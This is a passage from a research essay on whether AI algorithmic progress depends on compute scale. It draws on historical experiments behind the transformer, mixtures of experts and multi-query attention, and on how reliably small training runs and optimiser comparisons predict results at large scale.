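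For a company that wants to run many automated researchers, the main attraction of distillation is that the student model takes less compute to run. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* accepts an estimate that the efficiency of running models improves about threefold a year and attributes most of this to distillation. A company on fixed hardware could distil its best existing model, but to keep gaining this way it would need better teacher models, which it would have to get by means other than distillation.

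### What post-training is worth

Post-training includes training on example answers, training on human preferences and reinforcement learning. In 2023, Tom Davidson and colleagues roughly estimated the compute-equivalent gain from individual techniques, and most of their estimates were between 5-fold and 30-fold. Ho and Berg estimated in 2025 that the first reasoning models brought about a tenfold gain on GPQA and MATH, two sets of hard science and mathematics questions.

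These gains are large compared with those from most architecture changes, but each estimate is a single number, so it cannot show whether the gain grows with compute. Public data on post-training compute is also too limited to establish a trend. Ho's survey of the evidence lists only one yearly rate specific to post-training, a threefold improvement, which it takes from Anthropic's safety policy. Anthropic calls this figure an informal estimate and does not explain it.

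### Why reinforcement learning needs a capable model

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before answering. In the usual training method, the model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the answers, and an update makes the successful attempts more likely. Forethought thinks this method probably produced the largest single improvement in AI performance of the last few years, but calls its dependence on scale "deeply uncertain".

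This kind of reinforcement learning cannot work unless the model sometimes succeeds. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025), models attempted each problem 16 times, and each attempt was compared with the group's average. If all 16 fail, none is better than average and the model learns nothing from the problem. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)¹⁶.

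| Success rate per attempt | Groups of 16 with at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.6% |
| 1 in 100 | 15% |
| 1 in 20 | 56% |
| 1 in 10 | 81% |

A model that solves a problem once in 100 attempts therefore gets something to learn from about nine times as often as one that solves it once in 1,000. Larger and longer-trained models tend to start with higher success rates, and Ho thinks reasoning training would plausibly have been a waste of time on a model like GPT-2. But a small model can still learn from easier problems, because it solves them more often.

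*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied chess models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters. The models first learned to predict moves in human games, were then trained on written-out lines of play, and finally on puzzles with reinforcement learning. Even a 20-million-parameter model improved a good deal from reinforcement learning, so the method does not require a large model if the subject is narrow enough.

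Reinforcement learning worked better after more initial training. In chess, each tenfold increase in reinforcement-learning compute added a roughly constant number of points, and that number was higher for models initially trained on more games. The same pattern held in mathematics for a language model with 1 billion parameters as its initial training grew from 10 billion to 200 billion tokens. As total compute for the 20-million-parameter chess model rose, the best share to use for reinforcement learning went from 5% to 32%.

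More initial training takes more compute, but the choice of text may matter more than the size of the model. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports that adding 10 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text to the initial training of a 1-billion-parameter model increased the later gain from reinforcement learning far more than switching to a 4-billion-parameter model did. The larger model scored higher before reinforcement learning but gained little more from it than the smaller one did. Better data can therefore provide some of the starting ability that would otherwise come from scale.

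### Reinforcement-learning methods at larger budgets

A separate matter is whether improvements to the reinforcement-learning method itself depend on compute. Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours comparing methods, mostly on a model with 8 billion parameters. They described the share of problems solved, R, as an S-shaped function of reinforcement-learning compute, C:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

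R₀ is the starting score, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute needed for half of the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. If a new method has a higher ceiling, the compute-equivalent gain grows without limit as the score approaches the old ceiling. For example, more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, so according to those fits, no amount of compute would get the less precise version to 0.55.

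Some changes looked worse in short runs but better in long ones. Raising the limit on the model's answers from 14,000 to 32,000 tokens slowed early progress but led to a higher final score, and larger batches had a similar effect. These changes fit Josephson's definition of a compute-dependent advance more closely than the transformer does.

Other results point to milder scale dependence. When the group combined its best choices and then reversed them one at a time, most versions reached nearly the same ceiling and differed mainly in efficiency. For instance, replacing an older formula for the updates with the preferred one raised B from 1.77 to 2.01. If the ceilings are equal, the compute saved grows as C^(2.01/1.77 − 1), or about C^0.14, so ten times more compute increases the saving by a factor of only 1.4. The ceilings are uncertain because, as *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes,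 most runs with limited compute end long before the curve flattens.

Commercial models offer less controlled evidence. According to *RL Environments and RL for Science*, a newsletter article from the technology research firm SemiAnalysis, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and all its gains over 18 months came from post-training and more reinforcement-learning compute. If so, capabilities can improve a lot without a larger base model. But compute was not constant, since Khatri and colleagues report that reinforcement-learning compute grew more than tenfold from o1 to o3.

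A cleaner test would be hard to design. Forethought suggests that reinforcement learning matters mainly because it helps models with tasks unlike those they were trained on, and knows of no clear public proposal for measuring this benefit. The result would also depend on every earlier stage of training, so researchers would have to control many more choices than when they compare pretraining loss.

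### How much these gains weaken the premise

Better selection of training text is the clearest example here of a gain that does not depend on scale, since its advantage over older filters held from 10¹⁹ to 10²² FLOP. Strict filtering is a weaker example because its benefit fades, and distillation does not really count because it relies on compute already used on a teacher model. Reasoning training probably depends on scale, since it gains so much from a stronger starting model, but nobody has measured how strongly. There is hardly any evidence either way for synthetic data and training environments.

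A rough calculation shows how the undecided cases affect the share of progress that depends on scale. If the 12-fold data gain and the tenfold reasoning gain were both independent of scale and were multiplied by the MIT total of 3,360, the transformer and the better scaling recipe would still account for 55% of the result on a logarithmic scale. Another scale-independent tenfold gain, well within Davidson's range for a single technique, would lower their share to 47%. Without that extra gain, but with the reasoning gain counted as scale-dependent, the scale-dependent share would be 73%. The calculation mixes loss with benchmark scores and covers different years, so it shows only that post-training could determine whether most of the progress depends on scale.

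Data gains may also become harder to find. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that past improvements mostly drew on knowledge people already had, by filtering out poor text or paying experts for demonstrations. To surpass the best human experts, AI systems would have to produce better examples themselves, partly by using scarce compute for longer thinking. Forethought expects this to cause a one-time slowdown rather than a halt. It adds that data in many areas has already been approaching expert level, so if progress there has not slowed, the effect is probably small.

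## Were the big innovations found with small experiments?

Even if most past gains grew with training compute, researchers may not have needed much compute to discover them. Josephson claims that the largest past advances did need large amounts of compute "to develop and validate". The papers that introduced these advances describe their experiments in enough detail to check part of this claim.

### What "needed large compute" can mean

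The claim could concern any of four things:

- where someone conceived the idea, meaning the experiments that prompted it, if there were any
- where someone first showed that it worked, meaning the smallest run that gave convincing evidence
- where a developer confirmed it for production, meaning the trials that justified using it in an expensive training run
- where its benefit is largest, meaning the training compute at which it saves the most

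Gundlach and colleagues conclude that algorithmic progress has helped builders of large models more than builders of small ones. This does not show whether the innovations required large experiments to find, because a method that saves the most compute at 10²⁵ FLOP may already save a noticeable amount at 10¹⁸. A test can also need a lot of hardware but very little training. For example, testing a way of splitting a model across thousands of chips requires thousands of chips, even if the test is short and a researcher worked out the method on paper.

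These differences matter if hardware is fixed. If demonstrating an idea takes a lot of compute, automated researchers can't find out which of their ideas are good. If only confirmation takes a lot of compute, they can build up a stock of promising ideas but adopt them slowly. If only the benefit depends on scale, they can find and adopt ideas freely, but each idea helps less than it would if training runs kept growing.

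### The transformer on eight chips

Recurrent networks were slow to train because they processed text in order, which was clear without an experiment. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) credits Jakob Uszkoreit with proposing to replace them with self-attention. Researchers already used attention alongside recurrent networks, and a few had used it without them.

The group trained its models on one machine with eight P100 chips. The base model took 12 hours and 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the big model took three and a half days and 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. A single H100, a later chip, has a top speed of about 10¹⁵ operations per second. At that speed, it could do all the operations used to train the base model in about an hour.

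Both models beat every earlier system at translating English into German, but only the big one did so on English to French. There the base model scored 38.1 on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations, while the best earlier single model scored 40.6. The earlier systems that beat the base model had used at least 30 times as much compute, so its score was not discouraging, but a team that could train only the base model would have had a weaker case.

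These compute figures are probably too high, because the group multiplied training time by an assumed speed of 9.5 trillion operations per second, about 90% of a P100's maximum. The usual 6ND approximation gives about 10¹⁸ FLOP for the base model and 10¹⁹ for the big one.

According to the figures in "Attention Is All You Need", the big transformer took about a sixth as much compute as the most compute-intensive competing single model, and about a fiftieth as much as the most compute-intensive ensemble. The run was modest for 2017, though not tiny. It used about two millionths of the 10²⁵ FLOP used for the frontier models of early 2024.

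### Mixtures of experts, from 1991 to 2017

Researchers proposed mixtures of experts in 1991, but the idea brought no large gains to deep networks for more than two decades. Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017), in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, blame the delay on several practical obstacles. Chips were much faster at arithmetic than at switching between parts of a network, each expert saw only a small part of each batch of training examples, and moving data between chips was slow. Earlier studies had also used fairly small image datasets, which held too little information to train very large models.

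The demonstration took little compute. The team placed a layer of experts between two LSTM layers and trained the model for 15 hours on 16 K40 chips. At the speed they measured, training used about 6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. After ten passes through the same news text, the model predicted slightly better than the best published LSTM, using about a twelfth of the compute.

The team could also see the benefit grow with more training data. They compared an ordinary LSTM with a model that had 65,536 experts but needed about the same compute per word. The model with experts had 30% lower perplexity (the exponential of the loss) after 10 billion words and 39% lower after 100 billion. Judging by the operations per word, the longer run took roughly 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. However, the team needed 64 chips to hold the model's 68 billion parameters in memory, so a group with only a few chips could not have run this experiment,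 even with much more time.

Their translation experiments were larger. Vaswani and colleagues estimated them at 2.0 × 10¹⁹ FLOP for German and 1.2 × 10²⁰ for French. By the same method, the multilingual model that Shazeer and colleagues trained for 12 days on 64 K40 chips took about 2.5 × 10²⁰. The true figures are probably lower, because the estimates use a K40 speed more than twice the highest that Shazeer and colleagues measured in their language models. Even so, the multilingual run was among the larger translation runs of its time. Google's existing English-to-French system took 1.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP on the same basis.

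### Multi-query attention and its descendants

Most of the case for multi-query attention needed only algebra. In *Fast Transformer Decoding*, Shazeer (2019) calculated how much data a chip must fetch from memory per arithmetic operation while a transformer generates text. For texts of n tokens, a model of width d and a batch of b texts, this ratio is roughly proportional to n/d + 1/b. Sharing keys and values across h heads reduces the first term to n/(dh). Researchers could use this formula to predict the saving for a much larger model with more heads.

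He then tested speed and quality on models of about 200 million parameters, each of which took two to three hours to train on 32 TPU cores. By the 6ND approximation, each translation model took about 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP and each language model about 10¹⁹. All 14 models together took about 10²⁰. The large speedup already appeared at this size. Quality fell slightly, but it fell much more when he shrank the keys and values in other ways, such as using fewer heads.

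This experiment was very small by 2019 standards. Tensor parallelism, a method for splitting each layer of a model across chips, had appeared only two months earlier, and Barnett (2025) estimates in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* that the experiments behind it took about 7 × 10²² FLOP in total.

According to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, developers later modified multi-query attention, first into grouped-query attention and then into multi-head latent attention, and these later versions recovered most of the lost quality. In *GQA*, Ainslie, Lee-Thorp and colleagues (2023) let groups of heads share keys and values, a compromise between full sharing and none. They also converted existing models to multi-query attention with 5% of the original training compute, which suggests that a developer can test some changes on a large model without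 training another from scratch.

Barnett estimates that the experiments for grouped-query attention used 1.9 × 10²¹ FLOP, about 20 times the total for Shazeer's 14 models, and that those for multi-head latent attention used 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP, about 1,600 times that total. The table compares the three innovations in FLOP.

| Innovation | Early convincing result | Largest run in the original paper | Other large experiments of the time | Later versions (total for each paper) |
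|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ | 1.5 × 10²⁰ (single model); 1.2 × 10²¹ (ensemble) | – |
| Mixture of experts | 6 × 10¹⁷ | up to 2.5 × 10²⁰ | 1.4 × 10²⁰ (single model); 1.1 × 10²¹ (ensemble) | 1.2 × 10²³ (DeepSeekMoE) |
| Multi-query attention | 4 × 10¹⁸ | 10¹⁹ | 7 × 10²² (total for one paper) | 1.9 × 10²¹ (grouped-query); 1.6 × 10²³ (latent) |

### The objection to Josephson's claim

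A reader of Josephson's post objected that researchers had found all three of these innovations at around 10¹⁹ FLOP, about seven orders of magnitude below current frontier runs. If so, the claim that they needed large amounts of compute to develop is false. The reader guessed that the first signs of success took 5 to 100 times less compute than that, and thought that the larger runs had helped verify the results but were probably not essential. The reader also accepted that the versions in today's models probably depend on larger experiments.

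The original papers largely support this objection. The main exception is mixtures of experts, where the translation runs used well over 10¹⁹ FLOP, but the same team already had a clear result with less than 10¹⁸ FLOP. In the preprint behind the post, Sanderson and colleagues also accept that researchers may often identify such innovations in smaller experiments.

However, the objection covers only the three innovations that the post and preprint emphasise. It leaves out the Chinchilla scaling recipe, the other large scale-dependent change in the MIT reconstruction. Barnett puts DeepMind's experiments behind that recipe at 1.05 × 10²³ FLOP. This is nearly a fifth of the 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP used to train Chinchilla, so it must exclude that training run. Porian and colleagues later recovered the recipe with about 1/300 as much compute as DeepMind's experiments, but they knew what they were looking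 for.

### Whether "small" has grown

Josephson's post answers a similar point by Tom Davidson, who noted that algorithmic progress had not slowed even though fewer experiments worldwide were frontier-scale. Josephson calls this fair but suspects Davidson overlooks how much the meaning of "small" has changed at the leading companies. A hundred H100s running for a week at 40% of their top speed perform about 2.4 × 10²² operations, roughly 1,000 times as many as the big transformer took. A leading company may call that a small experiment, but few independent researchers could afford it.

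This answer is weaker than the original claim because it no longer includes the idea that discoveries need constant runs near the frontier. The remaining claim is that the minimum useful experiment has been getting larger, which would be a serious problem for researchers with few chips. But a company whose stock of chips stopped growing today could still run experiments on hundreds of H100s. It would have the same problem only if the minimum kept rising after its own training runs had stopped growing.

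The minimum could plausibly rise for two reasons, which lead to different forecasts. Experiments may have grown because researchers were designing methods for ever larger models, in which case experiments could stop growing once the models did. Or researchers may have used up the ideas that are easy to test. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* describes a sceptic's version of this second argument, in which new ideas take more and more experiments to find, so progress slows if compute is fixed. It is hard to tell the two explanations apart from the historical record because models grew throughout.

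### Growth that needed no new discovery

Another reply to the objection accepts that small experiments were enough to find the big innovations. If the gains from these innovations rise with scale, as the MIT fits imply for the transformer, part of the past progress came from using them in larger runs and needed no further discovery.

If compute stayed constant, researchers would have to find new ideas to replace the growth that larger runs used to provide. Their returns would therefore diminish faster than the historical trend suggests, even if experiments cost nothing.

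### Barnett's catalogue of 36 innovations

Barnett, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, looked at a wider set of 36 changes to pretraining that appear in Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3, including changes inherited from the models' predecessors. Both are open models whose developers had described their training in detail. For each change, he estimated the total compute used to train all the models in the paper that introduced it. He also recorded the hardware capacity, meaning the number of operations per second that all the chips in the experiment could perform together.

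Nine of the 36 innovations took negligible compute. Most of these are more efficient ways of doing the same calculation, so researchers didn't need to train a full model to check its quality. Testing them could still take many chips. The experiments for ZeRO, which saves memory when training across many chips, used hardware equivalent to about 50 H100s.

Among the other innovations, the compute used in the experiments grew by a factor of 2.53 a year (95% confidence interval: 1.86 to 3.38), and hardware capacity grew by a factor of 2.14. Falling prices explain only part of this growth, because computing performance per dollar grew by a factor of only about 1.3 a year.

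The growth supports Josephson's point that small experiments have become larger. But frontier training compute grew faster, by a factor of about 4.2 a year between 2012 and 2023. If both rates held over the same years, published experiments shrank by about 40% a year relative to the largest training runs. Barnett projects that by 2028 the typical innovation that requires a non-negligible amount of compute will take 10²⁴ FLOP in total. That is 1% to 10% of the training compute of frontier models in 2025.

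He also found that a strict limit on compute, set at either the training compute of GPT-2 or the capacity of eight H100s, would have ruled out only about half of the innovations. He concluded that such limits alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

The results changed a lot over time, which the total doesn't show. The following counts group his entries by date and show how many innovations had experiments that fit under each cap.

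| Cap (FLOP) | 2014–2021 | 2022–2023 | 2024 | All years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ | 7 of 15 | 4 of 13 | 0 of 8 | 11 of 36 |
| 10²¹ | 12 of 15 | 6 of 13 | 0 of 8 | 18 of 36 |
| 10²² | 14 of 15 | 9 of 13 | 1 of 8 | 24 of 36 |
| 10²³ | 15 of 15 | 11 of 13 | 3 of 8 | 29 of 36 |

A cap of 10²¹ FLOP would have allowed half of the innovations overall but none of the eight from 2024. The recent ones may not have needed so much compute, since developers with more chips tend to run larger experiments, and a paper that reports training a large model gets a high total even if the idea didn't require a large model. But the finding that half were possible under the cap comes mostly from older work.

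The result for hardware is less certain because 13 entries have no estimate of hardware capacity, and 12 of those used a lot of compute (at least 2.7 × 10²¹ FLOP). A hardware limit also restricts researchers less if they can run experiments for longer. Eight H100s running at 40% of their top speed would take less than four days to perform 10²¹ operations, but about a year to perform 10²³.

### Ideas and experiments that nobody counted

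Barnett describes his totals as a lower bound on the compute that researchers used, because papers seldom report failed or preliminary experiments. For example, he counts 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP for the transformer. Vaswani and colleagues write that Niki Parmar, a co-author, tested "countless model variants", but their results include fewer than 20 variations on the base model. Barnett's totals also leave out later work to check that an idea still helps at scale.

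Even so, the innovations may have required less compute than these totals. Researchers with spare chips have little reason to save compute. Barnett expects that under a strict compute limit they would run smaller experiments and abandon bad ideas sooner. They might also look for other kinds of innovation that need less compute to develop and are more useful in smaller models.

The answer also depends on which paper counts as an innovation's origin. For mixtures of experts, Barnett lists DeepSeekMoE, at 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP, because it is the version closest to the one in DeepSeek-V3. The smallest successful run of the 2017 version used almost 200,000 times less compute.

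Published work is not a fair sample of good ideas either. Barnett classifies seven of the 36 innovations as academic, including RMSNorm and FlashAttention. Groups with little compute can publish only what they have enough compute to test, so the literature would contain many ideas that need little compute even if most of the best ones needed a lot. The companies with the most compute keep many of their methods secret, and the catalogue includes no closed models. The missing innovations might have needed much more compute, but outsiders cannot check.

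The transformer, mixtures of experts and multi-query attention also had unusually large effects. A tenfold improvement is obvious in a single small run, but an improvement of a few percent can be hard to distinguish from random variation between runs. Researchers therefore tend to find the largest improvements early and with little compute, and the remaining ones may take more compute to detect.

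All three original papers came from Google, and Noam Shazeer co-wrote each of them. This fits the view that a few researchers with unusually good judgement matter more than the size of any one experiment. But Google could also run many small experiments, and the compute for a successful run does not include the compute used in the search that led to it.

Most importantly, a catalogue of successful innovations omits the ideas that worked in small runs but failed in large ones. Suppose 100 ideas look good at 10¹⁹ FLOP and only five still help at 10²⁵. The catalogue would include only those five, all of them found with small experiments. But a team that relied on the small runs alone to choose what to put into its next large model would be wrong about 95 of the 100 ideas.

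## How well do small experiments predict large ones?

A team with little compute can test an idea at several small sizes, see whether the benefit grows or fades as size increases, and extrapolate the trend to sizes it lacks the compute to run. Whether researchers need large experiments to find or confirm innovations depends largely on how often such forecasts are wrong.

### Extrapolating from a ladder of models

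To compare two methods, a researcher can use each one to train a series of models of increasing size, often called a ladder. The researcher then fits a curve to each ladder, relating loss to training compute, and extends both curves to predict which method will have lower loss at the target size and where the curves cross, if they do.

Suppose each ladder has five runs, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP. At 10¹⁸ FLOP, the middle of the ladder, the reducible loss is 1.00 with the old method and 1.05 with the new one. It falls as C^−0.050 with the old method and as C^−0.055 with the new one. The new method loses at every size tested, but the gap in loss narrows from 0.070 at the bottom of the ladder to 0.034 at the top. The curves cross where

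(C/10¹⁸)^0.005 = 1.05

This gives equal performance at 1.7 × 10²² FLOP, about 1,700 times the compute of the largest run. To match the new method, the old one needs 38% as much compute at 10¹⁸ FLOP and 1.9 times as much at 10²⁵ FLOP.

A researcher who ran only one size would reject the new method. Running several sizes could prevent this, but the forecast depends heavily on the difference between the two methods' scaling exponents.

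| Fitted difference in exponents | Crossing point (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| 0.003 | 1.2 × 10²⁵ |
| 0.004 | 2.0 × 10²³ |
| 0.005 (true value) | 1.7 × 10²² |
| 0.006 | 3.4 × 10²¹ |
| 0.007 | 1.1 × 10²¹ |

If random variation changes the loss of each run by about 0.005, the standard error of the difference is about 0.002. Adding or subtracting one standard error gives crossing points that differ by a factor of about 10,000. If the loss varies by 0.02, as Kaplan and colleagues estimated for their models, the standard error is 0.008. This is larger than the difference itself, so the researcher could not tell whether the curves cross.

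Researchers could halve the error either by running every model four times or by extending the ladder to cover 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP with the same number of runs. The longer ladder takes about twice as much compute as the repeats, but it gives researchers a better chance of noticing that a curve is not straight.

Small errors in loss matter so much because loss falls slowly with compute. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* that with an exponent of 0.05, a 2% change in loss can mean a 40% change in estimated compute.

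### Forecasting the loss of a known method

The best-known success is OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4. According to the company's 2023 technical report, researchers fitted a curve of the form L(C) = aC^b + c to models trained with at most 1/10,000 of GPT-4's compute. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, they used the curve to accurately predict the model's final loss on the company's internal code, which they had kept out of the training data.

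This shows that loss can follow a smooth curve over four orders of magnitude when developers train every model in the same way. But choosing between two methods takes more precision than planning a training run. Under Qiu and colleagues' rule, a 1% error in forecast loss corresponds to an error of about 20% in compute. A company can use such a forecast to estimate roughly what it will get for its money, but may not be able to tell whether a new idea saves 20% of the compute. Comparing two ladders that use the same data and code helps, because some errors cancel out.

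### Carrying settings from small models to large ones

A comparison of two methods at large scale is fair only if both have good settings, especially the learning rate. Researchers can try dozens of learning rates on a small model but not on a very large one, so they need a rule for adjusting the small model's best value to suit the large one.

The most influential rule is the maximal update parameterisation, or μP, which Greg Yang and colleagues developed. It sets the learning rate so that each training step changes a layer's output by about the same amount at any width. The widely used Adam optimiser changes every parameter by roughly the learning rate. A layer's output is a sum over its inputs, and the changes tend to reinforce each other, so doubling the number of inputs doubles the change in the output. To compensate, the developer halves the learning rate. If a learning rate of 0.004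 works best for the inner layers of a model 256 numbers wide, μP gives 0.0005 for a model 2,048 wide.

A later extension called CompleteP covers depth. It divides each block's output by the number of layers, so that the blocks in a deep model do not add up to too large a change.

Qiu and colleagues derived the equivalent rules for several newer optimisers and tested them on transformers with widths from 128 to 4,096 and depths from 3 to 192 layers. Reusing the small model's best learning rate worked better with these rules than without them. However, μP assumes extremely wide models, and for some optimisers the best learning rate still changed with width at realistic sizes. Dividing each layer's parameters into blocks of fixed size, or directly limiting the size of each update, mostly corrected this. They also mention larger experiments with Adam in which μP gave learning rates that were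 considerably too high, and they advise more careful study when the width changes by more than a factor of ten.

Researchers are still extending these rules. *Spectral Condition for μP under Width-Depth Scaling* (2026) reports tests of μP with the newer optimiser Muon. One version transferred the learning rate across widths fairly well, but another failed to transfer it across depths. *Let's Scale Step by Step* (2026) applies μP to mixtures of experts. A developer who invents an unusual architecture or optimiser may therefore need to derive a new rule before small runs can provide the right settings for large ones.

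The alternative is to fit the best settings directly. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) tuned optimisers at 12 combinations of model size and data, with models of up to about 520 million parameters, then fitted a formula to predict the best settings for a 1.2-billion-parameter model. For AdamW, the standard optimiser for language models, the predicted settings gave a loss within 0.003 of the best found by a full search at that size.

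### Choosing a dataset with small models

Most tests of extrapolation check one large model, usually the one its developers had already chosen, so the tests do not show whether a rejected option would have done better. Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *DataDecide* by training every option at full size.

DataDecide compared 25 training datasets, including popular collections of web text and filtered or mixed versions of them. It trained models of 14 sizes on each dataset, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, using three random seeds per size, for 1,050 models in total. Each model trained on 100 tokens per parameter. The project took about 820,000 H100 GPU-hours.

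The researchers ranked the datasets by the average score of the 1-billion-parameter models on ten multiple-choice benchmarks, and treated this ranking as correct. They then checked how many of the 300 possible pairs of datasets were ranked the same way using smaller models. Models with 150 million parameters, which took about 2% as much compute, gave the correct order for about 80% of the pairs. That left about 60 pairs wrong, compared with about 150 for random guessing. Many of the mistakes were probably between datasets of similar quality, where choosing the wrong one does little harm.

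Magnusson and colleagues tried eight ways of extrapolating from several model sizes, and none was better at choosing datasets, for the same compute, than ranking them at one small size. In principle, results at several sizes can reveal that one dataset will overtake another, which results at a single size cannot. The curves often appeared to cross, but the crossings were hard to distinguish from noise. Even at 1 billion parameters, scores on most benchmarks could have a standard deviation of as much as 2 percentage points between runs on the same dataset.

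These results support using small experiments, but not extrapolating precisely from them. They also cover a limited range of compute, since the largest models took about 7 × 10²⁰ FLOP, less than a ten-thousandth of the compute used for the frontier models of early 2024. How strict filtering should be depends on compute, so a ranking that holds at 1 billion parameters could still change in a much larger run.

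### Ideas that stop working

People who train frontier models report more trouble with small experiments. In an essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho quotes Alex Paino, who helped to pretrain OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many software innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." Paino has seen far more failed ideas than outsiders have, and companies rarely publish their failures. But in the quotation he doesn't give a failure rate or say how small the small runs were or how carefully anyone extrapolated from them. A single small run would not show that an idea helps less at larger sizes, but a ladder of runs at increasing sizes might.

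OpenAI evidently did not rely on small runs alone for GPT-4.5. *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes on a talk by people who trained the model, quotes one of them saying that the team had "a number of very large de-risking runs". Some problems also came from the hardware and software needed for a run that big. The team had to train across several computing clusters because no single one was large enough, and a small model on a few chips would not test the connections between clusters. One bug caused a crash only once every hundred or thousand steps.

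Two older studies from Google suggest that architectural ideas often fail to transfer, for different reasons. In one of them, *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Sharan Narang and colleagues (2021) put many published changes to the transformer into one codebase and found that most gave no meaningful improvement. Most of the changes that did help were minor or had been developed in that same codebase. The others mainly failed to transfer between implementations. Larger experiments by the original inventors might not have prevented this, but independent small experiments could have exposed it.

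In *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, Yi Tay and colleagues (2022) trained ten architectures at a range of sizes and found that the best one at one size was not always the best at another. This is stronger evidence against choosing an architecture from a single small run. It does not show that a well-designed ladder of runs at increasing sizes would have failed, because they found the changes in ranking by comparing several sizes.

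### Why optimiser gains shrink

Optimisers provide the most detailed evidence on fading gains. An optimiser turns the error signal from each batch of text into a change to the model's parameters. AdamW adjusts the size of the change separately for each parameter. Muon treats a layer's parameters as a matrix, breaks the error signal down into independent directions and takes equally large steps in all of them, so the model still makes progress in directions where the signal is weak.

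Inventors of new optimisers have often claimed that their methods train a model twice as fast as AdamW. To test such claims, Wen, Hall and colleagues trained models of 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters with 11 optimisers, including AdamW, on one to eight times the Chinchilla amount of text. They measured how many more tokens AdamW needed to reach the same loss. The best optimisers, including Muon, were about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW in the smallest models but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion parameters. A curve fitted to 16 runs predicted that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters with the Chinchilla amount of text.

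Much of the claimed twofold gain came from poorly tuned baselines. Several earlier studies had used GPT-3's AdamW settings, and tuning the learning rate alone could make AdamW up to twice as fast in a 100-million-parameter model. Comparing unfinished runs was also misleading, because the ranking of optimisers could change as the learning rate fell towards the end of training. Stopping early is less risky when choosing data. In the DataDecide experiments, ranking datasets using partly trained models worked as well as using fully trained ones that had used the same compute.

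Qiu and colleagues found that whether the gain fades at scale depends on the settings. They trained models with 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They adjusted the learning rate with μP and reduced weight decay (which shrinks the parameters slightly at each step) in proportion to the model's width. With these adjustments, Muon and two related optimisers stayed about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW at every size. When they left the settings unchanged, the advantage quickly disappeared. When they applied a rule designed for AdamW to Muon, Muon was less than 1.1 times as fast as AdamW at the largest size.

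The experiments differed in other ways too, including the training text and the number of tokens in each batch, so bad settings may not explain the whole disagreement. But Wen, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*, a follow-up by some of the same researchers, also found that the decline was at least partly fixable. In many layers, only the direction of the parameter matrix matters and not its overall size. If the matrix grows, a step of the same length changes its direction less, so the layer learns more slowly. Their method, Hyperball, fixes the size of the matrix and the relative length of each step:

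new matrix = R × Normalize(W − ηR × Normalize(u))

Here W is the current matrix, u is the update proposed by the optimiser, η is the learning rate and R is the fixed size. Normalize rescales a matrix to size one. At 1.2 billion parameters, AdamW needed 20% to 30% more tokens to match Muon with Hyperball, but only about 10% more to match Muon without it. With Hyperball, the best learning rate changed by a factor of only about 1.4 across a wide range of widths and depths, compared with 2 to 4 without Hyperball.

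The ladder correctly showed that ordinary Muon's advantage was shrinking, but it could not show whether the idea behind Muon was the cause. The explanation came from theory and more experiments at modest sizes, without a frontier-scale run. The size of the gain at the frontier remains unclear. In one larger test, an 8-billion-parameter model reached a loss 0.04 lower with Muon and Hyperball than with AdamW, but the researchers chose the settings for both runs by hand.

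### From the nanoGPT speedrun to larger models

The Muon optimizer came from the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set loss as quickly as possible. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists Kimi K2, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 among the very large models that developers have since trained with it. Kimi K2 has about a trillion parameters and trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, using a modified version of Muon. A contest on small models therefore produced an idea that developers found useful at the frontier, but we can't tell from its adoption alone how much compute it saves there.

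The speedrun gives a poor estimate of how much Muon helps. One of its tracks fixes the model and the data and counts training steps. AdamW needed 5,625 steps to reach a loss of 3.279, about 1.7 times as many as the 3,325 that tuned Muon needed. Even the most favourable controlled comparison above found a gain of 1.4 times for larger models. The AdamW result came from a single run, and its settings may have been worse than Muon's.

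The contest would also have understated Hyperball's value. Adding it to Muon left the number of steps at 3,325 and lowered the loss by less than 0.001, yet at 1.2 billion parameters it at least doubled Muon's advantage over AdamW. Contestants may have tuned ordinary Muon so well for this small model that there was little room for improvement. Hyperball mainly helps an optimiser keep working well as model size changes, which a contest with a fixed model size cannot measure.

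### Predicting loss is easier than predicting capability

All the optimiser comparisons above use loss, but companies want models that can do useful work. One common approach makes the forecast in two steps. It predicts loss from compute, then predicts benchmark accuracy from loss with an S-shaped curve:

accuracy = a / (1 + e^(−k(L − L₀))) + b

The constants a, b, k and L₀ come from smaller models. If those models all score near zero, or no better than guessing, their scores provide little information about where the curve starts to rise.

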